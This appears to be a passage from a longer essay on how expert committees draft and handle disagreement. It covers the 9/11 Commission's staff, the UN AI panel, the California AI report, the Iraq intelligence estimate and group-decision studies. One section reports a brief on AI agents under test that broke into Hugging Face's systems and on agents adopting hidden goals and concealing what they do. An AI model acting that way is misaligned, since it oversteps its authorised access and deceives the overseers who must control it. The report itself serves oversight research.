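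Zelikow also wanted all instructions to staff to go through him. In a 2010 interview (Miller Center, *Interview 2 with Philip Zelikow*, 2019), he recalls that the commissioners "bristled" at this. They agreed that commissioners could phone staff with questions, but staff had to report the calls. This was partly because an answer might need facts from three teams, and partly because a junior investigator who hoped for a reference might tell a commissioner what the commissioner wanted to hear.

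Staff reviewed one another's work, sometimes bitterly, before any commissioner saw it. Commissioners then struggled to find a staff member who would dispute a finding, which Zelikow considered an advantage. It was also a drawback, because commissioners who saw only the agreed version might not learn how close the argument had been. Experts sometimes present a united front to the public, but here the staff presented one to the commissioners, who were responsible for the report.

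### An outline that most members had not seen

Ernest May, a Harvard historian and Zelikow's senior adviser, described the drafting in *When Government Writes History* (May, 2005). By mid-March 2003, he and Zelikow had outlined the report in 16 chapters, down to the sub-subheadings. They showed the outline to Kean, Hamilton and two senior staff, but kept it from the other eight commissioners until late spring because they feared a partisan argument about the report's structure. The commission then endorsed it almost without debate.

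Zelikow remembers developing the table of contents later in 2003. He and May could be describing different versions, but May's account is more detailed and was written only a year after the report came out. If May is right, staff and the two leaders chose the form of the report before most members had a say.

The members later changed the outline. A Democratic commissioner proposed opening with the day of the attacks, a Republican seconded him, and the rest agreed. They also cut six planned chapters of recommendations to two. But they kept the outline's most important feature, the plan to write a narrative history rather than a list of findings. Hamilton saw that this would at least delay a partisan split, because members could debate what had happened before debating what to do about it.

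### Testing the text in public

Each public hearing began with a staff statement of what the investigators had found so far. Elizabeth Drew, whom beSpacific quotes, counted 17 of these interim reports. Staff sometimes worked on them through the night, and once debated at length whether "Islamism" and "Islamic extremism" meant the same thing. By the time they wrote the final report, they had already agreed on wording for many disputed passages, and outsiders had had months to challenge it. Officials had also cleared the statements for release, which made it harder for them to hold up the final text.

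Air Force officers had testified that they responded coherently on the morning of the 9/11 attacks and almost caught up with the hijacked planes. According to Zelikow, the commission's staff reconstructed events down to the second and found this account false, and the Air Force had to concede that the staff were right. The ten part-time commissioners could hardly have done this work themselves.

The commission's staff also needed legal powers and money. The commission had to subpoena the air defence command and the aviation regulator because they were slow to hand over records. Congress first provided $3 million, which was far too little, and the budget eventually reached about $14 million. That paid for more than 50 professional staff, who worked through about 2.5 million documents and more than 1,200 interviews. A committee without those powers or that budget could hire equally talented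 people and still have to rely on what agencies or companies chose to tell it.

Staff also had to decide how to report who had authorised fighter pilots to shoot down hijacked planes. Some suspected that Vice President Cheney gave the order and President Bush approved it afterwards, but they couldn't prove it. They put every piece of evidence on one sheet of paper, wrote alternative versions of the passage, and published one that said they were uncertain and why. An integrated safety analysis should treat conflicting evidence the same way.

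### What unanimity and loyalty cost

May was proud of the report but thought it had weaknesses. It avoided the question of whether American foreign policy had contributed to the attackers' anger, because the commissioners thought that policy too controversial to discuss in the history. It also put contradictory claims side by side and left the reader to guess which was true. For example, it says that public scepticism about missile strikes in 1998 probably affected later decisions about using force against Osama bin Laden, and then that Clinton's national security adviser felt no constraint.

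The weakness that troubled May most was that the report was "too balanced". At least half of the professional staff came from national security agencies or the congressional committees that oversee intelligence, partly because they already had security clearances and the commission was short of time. Many felt loyal to the agencies they were investigating, and some expected to return to them. As they revised one another's drafts, they added praise for the agencies alongside the criticism, and May thought some of the praise was undeserved.

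Only this last problem is clearly about staffing. The commissioners would have avoided foreign policy whoever wrote the drafts, because they wanted a unanimous report. May gives no examples of the undeserved praise, but his criticism is more credible than most because he was one of the report's general editors. Kojm and Klein defend the restraint, arguing that unanimity was perhaps the main reason both parties trusted the report, and that the commissioners could not have been unanimous if they had ruled on which president was more to blame.

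### A strong history and weaker recommendations

Reviewers praised the narrative in the 9/11 Commission's report. The novelist John Updike compared it to the King James Bible, another masterpiece written by a committee. Falkenrath (2004), in a review also titled *The 9/11 Commission Report*, predicted that the first nine chapters would become a basic text for students and officials. But he had worked on homeland security in the Bush White House, and he also argued that the recommendations were not based on the history. The judge Richard Posner called the commission's analysis superficial and its plans for reorganising the government unsound. A former CIA officer, in a Jamestown Foundation review with the same title, thought most of the 41 recommendations were sound.

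The critics mainly attacked the proposal for a director of national intelligence, an official above all the US intelligence agencies. The National Interest's *Unintelligent Design*, by the former CIA analyst Paul Pillar, points out that the idea was years old and concludes that it can't have been a response to the investigators' findings. That doesn't follow, because an old idea can suit new evidence. But the commission needed to show that such a director would have made the failures described in its history less likely. Zelikow writes that he never believed a director would have prevented the attacks, and that he can't see how one would argue this.

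Pillar had also accused the staff of wanting the new post from the start. Zelikow replies that neither he nor his deputy nor May advocated it in 2003, and that the proposal rested on what they learned about how badly the agencies were managed. He adds that serious work on the recommendations began only in 2004. This suggests that lack of time was part of the problem, since the staff had spent most of the previous year on the facts. The same people worked on the history and the recommendations, so the quality of the staff can't by itself explain why one was better than the other.

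### The director's conflicts of interest

The commission had to judge how Condoleezza Rice, George W. Bush's national security adviser, had responded to warnings about al-Qaeda. Zelikow had worked with Rice in George H. W. Bush's White House and had written a book with her. *Philip Zelikow* (Eggen, 2004) reports that Rice also brought him in for a month before the younger Bush took office. Zelikow attended briefings by the counterterrorism official Richard Clarke and recommended changes to the structure of Rice's future staff.

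In 2003, the Family Steering Committee, a group of victims' relatives, asked Philip Zelikow, the 9/11 Commission's staff director, to step aside from some of the work. Its *Staff Director Zelikow and Transition Briefings* (2004) demanded his resignation, but Kean and Hamilton, who led the commission, kept him. Zelikow had agreed not to question Condoleezza Rice or write about the handover between the Clinton and Bush administrations. The handover took up about a page of the commission's report.

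Those limits were narrow. Zelikow still led the interviews with Clarke, although other staff asked questions too. Clarke was accusing Rice's White House of neglecting the threat, so his evidence was as relevant to Rice's record as her own evidence was. Recusal also could not cover Zelikow's general influence, because he helped to choose the staff, design the outline and edit the whole text.

In 2008 the journalist Philip Shenon published a book claiming that investigators believed Zelikow had tried to minimise criticism of the Bush administration. Secrecy News' *Inside the 911 Commission* reports that nine of the ten commissioners rejected the charge. So did Michael Hurley, who had led one of the teams. They were defending their own work, but other evidence supports them. Zelikow recalls that the White House found him confrontational and that Bush's chief of staff called him a bully. May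 thought the text was too gentle with both presidents and their advisers, as one would expect from a search for unanimity even under an unbiased director. The evidence doesn't show that Zelikow slanted the report, but some of the families who had campaigned to create the commission lost trust in it because of his appointment.

Zelikow also had an intellectual stake. In 1998 he had co-written an article warning of catastrophic terrorism, and Pillar had argued against overreacting to such warnings. The commission's report later criticised Pillar's view. When Zelikow defended that criticism in 2007, he mentioned this "personal interest".

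### How the National Academies check their committees

The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which are private bodies that advise the government, treat those two kinds of stake differently. They define a conflict of interest as a financial or other interest that could significantly impair a person's objectivity or give anyone an unfair competitive advantage. They count a strong opinion as a bias and address it by appointing people with other opinions. Under a 1997 law, the Academies must publish the names of proposed committee members for public comment. They may keep a member with a conflict only if it is unavoidable and they disclose it. The law applies to committee members, so it would not have covered a staff director like Zelikow.

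A sponsor, often a federal agency, pays for a "consensus study" and agrees on its question with the Academies, but has no control over the conclusions. Unpaid experts hear evidence in public and deliberate in private, while professional staff organise the work, do research and help draft the report.

The Academies then send the draft to outside reviewers, whose names the committee doesn't learn until publication. The committee must answer their comments in writing, although it doesn't have to accept them. Independent monitors decide whether the answers are good enough before the Academies release the report. These steps make it hard for staff to drop an awkward comment when they merge the others, or to make it vague. But the comments and answers stay confidential, so readers can't check whether the committee changed the text because of the evidence behind an objection.

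All this often takes more than a year. In March 2025 an Academies committee reporting on AI and biological weapons judged that AI tools could help to design toxins but could not yet design a new virus, partly because the data to train them did not exist. That September, researchers in California announced that they had used AI to design working viruses that infect bacteria. The designs were based on a known virus, so they did not refute the committee's judgment, but a minister relying on its report would already have needed an update. If a committee publishes only once, careful staff and review cannot keep its advice up to date.

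### Why governments didn't trust UN staff with the text

When governments set up the UN's scientific panel on AI, many worried about the UN's staff. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke explains that UN bodies with overlapping responsibilities for AI compete for shrinking donations. They fight over mandates, lobby governments and interpret rules to suit themselves. An agency that runs training programmes, for example, could gain if the panel found that countries needed more training. Oweke represented 134 developing countries in the negotiations, so he knows what governments said they wanted. But his bloc wanted governments to have some say in how the panel ran, so he was not neutral about who should guide it.

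According to Oweke, governments wanted the UN to provide administration and logistics but stay out of the panel's procedures and findings. They also did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat and preferred to draw on a wider group of agencies.

Governments got only part of what they wanted. The United Nations names the head of that office, Amandeep Singh Gill, as the secretariat's coordinator. Nine rapporteurs come from other parts of the UN: three from UNESCO, two each from the telecommunications agency and the human rights office, and one each from the industrial development agency and the peacekeeping department. The staff list doesn't show whether these people took notes, advised members or wrote text. If they wrote text, governments did not get the separation they wanted.

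The clearest rule covers the three drafters from the UN University, who answer to the panel on substance and to their university on administrative matters. They must also meet the secretariat's deadlines and share their work with it, so the technology office could follow the drafting and influence its pace without having authority over the text.

Substance isn't always separable from administration. If the coordinator set a Friday deadline for a section on open-weight models, that would be an administrative decision, but it might also determine whether the section explained what the answer depends on. The rule doesn't specify who would settle a dispute over such a decision. The public evidence shows whom the drafters answered to, but not how the arrangement worked from day to day, so we can't tell whether it protected the panel's independence.

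The panel's members probably depended on staff a lot. They held more than 60 meetings online but only one in person, and Oweke notes that most were unfamiliar with UN procedure. The founding resolution gave them no working rules, so they had to write their own. People who know an institution's rules have influence even if they only advise on what is allowed. The panel also had one drafter for every 13 members, whereas the 9/11 Commission had at least five professional staff for each commissioner. The panel had three months to write the report, so even better-protected drafters might have left the same gaps.

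Some researchers trusted the technology office more than governments did. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested that the office set the criteria for experts, screen applications and propose a list for governments to approve. They cited its success with an earlier UN advisory body on AI. But they wanted the experts to draft the annual report, and suggested appointing some of them as generalists to combine the work of four specialist groups. Staff would then have more influence over who sits on the panel and less over what it writes.

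### California's experts wrote their own report

California went further in letting experts do the writing. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most powerful AI models. He then sought advice from Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They led a small group of researchers who published a draft in March 2025, took public comments for about three weeks and released *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June.

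The researchers describe how tobacco and oil companies knew more about the dangers of their products than the public did, and did not reliably share what they knew. They conclude that AI companies should have to disclose more about safety, that outsiders should test their models, and that the law should protect employees who report dangers. The argument is easy to follow, so a reader who thinks AI companies are already open enough can see which premise to dispute. In June, the researchers added that the evidence that AI could help people make biological and other weapons had grown since their March draft, citing the developers' own assessments.

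The experts had an easier task, which may explain some of this clarity. They did not have to satisfy ten politicians or 40 panel members from around the world, and no company could veto a sentence. They also avoided one of the hardest arguments by not endorsing or opposing any particular bill. They spent about as long revising their report as the UN panel spent on its entire report.

Experts who write the report themselves can still have conflicts of interest. Li had co-founded an AI company and had publicly opposed the vetoed bill. Under the Academies' rules, the company might count as a conflict and her opposition as a bias. California also had no independent monitor who had to approve the researchers' responses to public comments.

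Rishi Bommasani, one of the two lead writers of the California report, also worked on the EU Code and the International AI Safety Report. Few people know the technology and can also turn a hundred comments into a clear page, so committees compete for the same writers. Sharing writers makes a competent draft more likely, but it also means the California report is not fully independent of the other two.

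## Is it better to publish disagreement or to settle it?

Members who still disagree after the last meeting can publish both views or find wording broad enough to cover both. The UN's scientific panel on AI faced that choice in its first report, in July 2026. The United Nations says in the report that the panel's mandate is to document scientific "consensus and disagreements", but in the disclaimer the members claim a broad consensus and add that nobody has to endorse every point. They also affirm their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement with the findings, where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous".

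### A floor or a centre

Maria Ressa, the journalist who chairs the panel with Bengio, called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" and "the minimum we all agree on" at its launch, according to a UN transcript. She said that with 40 scientists "you build toward the center". The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) also reports that the panel included only findings that had broad scientific consensus.

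These descriptions are inconsistent. If all 40 members agreed to everything in the report, they didn't need the disclaimer, and if some reject some of its findings, the report isn't a minimum. A floor and a centre can also be far apart. In the amalgamated passage on Heron, the floor of the members' concern about a serious attack is 0.1 per cent and the centre is 4 per cent, and a minister would prepare differently for each.

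Ressa added that contested findings needed "the most evidence and the most negotiation". It is good to ask for more evidence, but negotiation is a worse reason than evidence to publish or drop a finding. She may only have meant discussion.

A week after the launch, Tucker and colleagues accused the panel of smoothing over disagreement. They slightly misquote the disclaimer as saying that no member endorses every point, which would be a bigger admission than the panel made. But they are right that the panel gives no rule for settling disagreements between members. They want the panel to print competing scientific views with the basis for each, and to say how confident it is in each finding. They also note that advanced AI and catastrophic risk get more space than the everyday harms of existing systems, which matches the research interests of some prominent members. Because the panel doesn't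 explain how it ranked its topics, readers can't tell whether this emphasis was a judgement or a result of who its members were.

The panel lists seven areas where it can't yet draw confident conclusions, including the effects of AI on jobs. But a gap in the evidence is different from a disagreement between members. One member may expect mass unemployment and another very little, yet both could sign a sentence saying that the research is inconclusive, and the reader would learn neither member's reasons.

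Another critic objects to a sentence that everyone could accept, the panel's definition of AI. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, points out that the definition doesn't mention the people who develop and train AI. He thinks the members were trying to be neutral but obscured who is accountable, even though they write elsewhere that design and deployment decisions are the main causes of harm. The panel may have inherited the omission from the OECD, which referred to "human-defined objectives" in its 2019 definition but dropped the phrase in its 2023 revision. A definition can also leave out the makers of a technology without denying that they are responsible for it.

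The panel had little time. At its first meeting, according to the UN's *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, António Guterres expected it to establish working methods, set priorities, form working groups and deliver an assessment within a few months. Ressa said that members wrote the text in about a month and a half. The short schedule is a good reason for not printing competing views, since it takes time to write up each side in terms that its supporters recognise, but a poor reason for not stating a decision rule, which needs only a sentence. The fuller report planned for 2027, mentioned in The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, will be a fairer test of how the panel handles disagreement.

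### What the panel has published since

The panel does not appear to have answered this criticism in public. The UN has responded to a different complaint, about members' and donors' interests. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports on links between the panel and people who financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

The panel's website lists one other publication, a September brief on an incident that summer. AI agents under test at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), gives two lessons. The "default interpretation" is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more serious lesson is that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their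 own and hide what they do. The panel separates what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents, and declines to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or how soon it could happen. The brief is clearer than most of the July report, perhaps because 40 people can examine one incident more closely than a whole technology.

The press release doesn't explain how members settled their differences. On the page for the *Thematic Brief on AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the panel promises to post updated versions and keep the earlier ones available, so outsiders will be able to see changes made after publication but not those made before it.

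Members were more open about disagreement when they spoke to reporters. In The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*, Bengio distinguishes what scientists know about AI risks from what they can plausibly extrapolate, and he says experts still disagree about the extrapolations. Joëlle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive on the panel, said at the same event that "investing in fear is not that helpful". She was answering a question about a former Anthropic employee's warnings, not about the brief. Still, the panel gives readers no way to find out whether she would have chosen the press release's phrase that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling".

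### A note near the back

Bengio's other committee works under a different rule. For the first edition of the International AI Safety Report, the UK government let members of the advisory panel have their differing views noted if the chair overruled them. Only one nominee appears to have used this right in the interim version of May 2024. In a short note near the end of the main text, Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, objected to the negative tone but did not dispute a particular finding. He feared the tone would make policymakers think the outlook was bleak whatever they did.

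So the rule meant to protect dissenters produced very little information about the science. One possible reason is that the writers had already described opposing opinions in the main text, so sceptics had less to add. Another is that a note carries the name of the nominee's country, so it can look like a diplomatic protest. Nominees could also achieve more by commenting early, while the wording was still open. We can't infer from the lack of notes that the other nominees agreed with everything.

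Describing disagreement in the main text also had a drawback. Computer Weekly's article on the interim version, *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety*, opened with the lack of agreement. It mentioned only in a paragraph further down that the experts had broadly agreed that governments needed to understand the technology better.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed notes of dissent for the UN panel too, along with an advisory council that could amend the report by a two-thirds majority. Readers would have known that any amendment had the support of at least two-thirds of the council. But a two-thirds rule doesn't prevent the discursive dilemma, so a council that amended a report one clause at a time could make it contradict itself. The proposal was meant to encourage political support, and it might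 have done so while weakening the report's reasoning.

### The dissents in the Iraq estimate

American intelligence agencies have printed dissents for much longer. A National Intelligence Estimate is their joint judgement on a question such as whether a country is building nuclear weapons. An official at the National Intelligence Council oversees the draft, agency representatives go through it together line by line, and the agency heads approve it. An agency that can't accept a judgement may record its own view, traditionally in a footnote.

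Mark Lowenthal, who used to help run this process, describes the bargaining in his textbook *Intelligence: From Secrets to Policy*. Agencies trade concessions, and sometimes object to a passage they don't care about so they can later drop the objection in return for something else. If one agency thinks an event is likely and another thinks it unlikely, they may settle on a "moderate" chance that neither believes in. Critics call the result the lowest common denominator. The right to a footnote should make such compromises less common, because an agency can keep its view without changing everyone else's, but in practice agencies then fight over whose view goes in the main text.

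The most notorious estimate, on Iraq's weapons, dates from October 2002. The agencies wrote it in about three weeks because senators wanted it before they voted on going to war. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Three parts of the government dissented on particular points:

- The State Department's intelligence bureau thought the evidence did not make a compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear weapons programme.
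- The Energy Department, which has the government's experts on enriching uranium, thought the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were probably not for that purpose. It still accepted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.
- Air Force intelligence doubted that Iraq was developing small drones mainly to deliver chemical or biological weapons.

After the invasion, inspectors found evidence that supported the dissenters on all three points. But the right to dissent doesn't help when everyone makes the same mistake, and no agency had dissented from the mistaken judgement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

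The dissents had little effect on the decision to go to war. The State Department's main objection was in the estimate's opening summary, but few people studied the details. In 2003 a White House official told reporters that the president and his national security adviser had not read the footnotes, and in 2004 the Washington Post reported that no more than six senators had read beyond the summary. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 inquiry, the text setting out the State Department's doubts about a report that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa was accidentally put in the section on aluminium tubes, partly because the agencies had worked so fast.

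The public learned even less about the disagreement, because the unclassified paper that the agencies published the same month left out many of their caveats and did not name the agencies that disagreed. The Senate committee concluded that these omissions misrepresented the agencies' judgements. Ordinary readers therefore had the impression that the agencies nearly agreed. Officials with security clearances could have read about the disagreement, but most didn't.

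### What the agencies changed afterwards

The 2004 law that reorganised American intelligence required the agencies to make more use of alternative analysis, in which analysts test other explanations. A directive in 2007 told analysts to separate evidence from assumptions and to explain how uncertain they were. A later version assigns probability ranges to words, so that "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent. This makes it harder to compromise on "moderate chance", because two agencies with estimates of 20 and 80 per cent can see that no word covers both.

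They also changed where they put dissents. The first judgement in the 2007 estimate on Iran, made with high confidence, was that the country had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. The same paragraph records that the Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council had only moderate confidence that the halt covered the entire programme, so anyone who read the main finding would also see who disagreed, about which part, and by how much. Even so, many people who discussed the estimate missed that "programme" excluded Iran's declared civilian enrichment of uranium, which a footnote explained.

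When President Biden asked the agencies in 2021 how the Covid-19 pandemic began, they went further and published a split with no majority for either explanation. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured natural exposure to an infected animal, with low confidence. One agency favoured a laboratory accident, with moderate confidence, and analysts at three others could not choose. The agencies added that they differed mostly over how to weigh intelligence reports against scientific publications. This addition makes the text better than an amalgamation of views, because readers can see why the agencies disagreed, but it left the president's question unanswered.

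### Arguing before the decision

The evidence on intelligence estimates comes from a few famous cases. Psychologists have tested more systematically whether disagreement helps a group decide, but only with small groups and short tasks.

In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hidden profile, this time a choice between four job candidates. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate at the start hardly ever found the right one. Groups that started out divided did significantly better, even if no member had preferred the right candidate, and better still if one had.

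The researchers traced the improvement mainly to more intense discussion, and less to a reduction in bias. Members who disagreed had to explain themselves and so brought up facts that only they knew. Stasser and Titus found no such benefit, so the benefit may depend on the task. A committee divided over how much risk to accept could argue as intensely without finding a correct answer.

A committee whose members already agree can create an argument artificially. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, asked 120 business students to work in groups on a company's strategy. They compared three methods:

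- **Devil's advocacy.** Half the group drafts a recommendation and its assumptions. The other half criticises them, and the group revises until both halves can accept the result.
- **Dialectical inquiry.** The second half instead builds a rival plan from opposite assumptions, and the two halves debate until they agree on which assumptions to keep.
- **Consensus.** The group talks freely until everyone can accept a recommendation.

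Judges rated the recommendations and assumptions from both forms of structured conflict, dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy, above those from consensus. Dialectical inquiry also produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But students in the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to work together again and to accept their group's decision. Schweiger and others later studied 120 managers and found the same advantage in quality, and the managers minded the conflict less once they had practised it.

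A critic assigned to disagree may be less useful than one who really does. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* that people thought more originally about a problem when they faced someone who sincerely disagreed with them. When they faced someone playing the part, they tended to think of more support for their own side. This supports appointing people who disagree, as multi-stakeholder committees do, provided that they disagree about the evidence and say what they know.

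None of these experiments tested the effect of publishing disagreement. A committee could argue in private, publish one agreed text, and still get the whole benefit that the psychologists measured. Publishing the argument could even reduce that benefit. In 1993 the US Federal Reserve agreed to release transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after a delay of five years. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008) found that members became less willing to disagree openly with the chairman's proposals. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) found that less experienced members prepared more thoroughly but debated less freely. The researchers judged the overall effect to be positive.

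This matters for the UN panel because Tucker and colleagues ask for records of its deliberations and for competing views in its reports. The Federal Reserve's experience gives some reason to hesitate about the records, at least if they name the speakers. It is less relevant to the competing views, since a panel can publish two positions without revealing who defended them.

### The case for one voice

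The main argument for settling disagreement is that united advice has more influence. In *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011), the political scientist Jordan Tama studied about fifty American commissions on national security created since 1981. He argues that commissions can bring about reform because politicians trust a group of respected people from both parties more than they trust one another. Agreement among members adds to that trust. A senator who can't judge a plan to reorganise the intelligence agencies can see that five Republicans and five Democrats signed it, and can tell voters so.

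The 9/11 Commission is his strongest example. Within five months of its unanimous report, Congress created the post of director of national intelligence, which the commission had proposed. If two members had published a dissent on that proposal, the Pentagon's allies in Congress, who disliked the idea, would have quoted the dissent heavily.

But unanimity can't explain most of this, because Tama finds that commissions have more effect when a government creates them in response to a crisis and gives them a narrow mandate. The 2006 Iraq Study Group also had ten members from the two parties, who agreed on 79 recommendations. President Bush responded the next month by sending more troops, although the group had hoped to see most combat brigades leave by early 2008. He later adopted some of its other ideas.

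The effect of unanimity is also hard to measure. Commissions work hard to agree, so there are few divided reports to compare with unanimous ones. Members may find it easier to agree on modest proposals, which governments also find easier to adopt. If so, unanimous reports would be adopted more often even if officials didn't care whether anyone had dissented. As with the National Security Commission on AI, adoption doesn't measure the quality of the advice.

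### What unity is worth

Suppose that limiting Heron to a hosted service would prevent 80 per cent of the expected harm from attacks, but some members won't sign that recommendation. Everyone would sign a call to "consider appropriate safeguards", which would prevent 20 per cent. If officials follow a unanimous report 90 per cent of the time and a divided one 40 per cent of the time, the weaker recommendation prevents 18 per cent of the harm on average and the stronger one 32 per cent, so the committee should publish its disagreement. But if everyone would sign a compromise that would prevent 50 per cent of the harm, the unanimous report would prevent 45 per cent on average, and settling would be clearly better.

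Agreement is therefore very valuable when members concede little to reach it. The EU group's members conceded more when they replaced an explanation of long-term risks with a footnote about who found those risks realistic. Nobody knows these percentages for a real committee, and studies of adoption like Tama's provide only half of them.

The calculation also leaves out what readers can learn later. A member might write that Heron's 30 test systems were too easy to attack, and that repeating the result on hardened systems would change their mind. A minister who follows the majority today would then know which result to look for in six months, but couldn't learn this from a unanimous text with softened wording.

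Publishing dissents also has drawbacks. An official who doesn't want to act can quote one as proof that the science is unsettled. If one member out of 40 writes a note as long as the finding it disputes, readers may assume that the panel was evenly split. Printing the number of members on each side would prevent that, and so would putting the note beside the finding, where readers can compare its reasons with the majority's.

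A committee can sometimes publish a disagreement and still agree on its recommendations. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission that investigated the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger. He found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. He threatened to take his name off the report unless the commission printed his analysis, and it did so as an appendix. The main report kept its agreed recommendations, which NASA began carrying out. Two of the 135 shuttle missions ended in disaster, or about 1 in 68. Feynman's appendix is now better known than the rest of the report. But he had a Nobel Prize and was dying of cancer, so he had less to lose from a quarrel than a government's nominee or a company's representative would.
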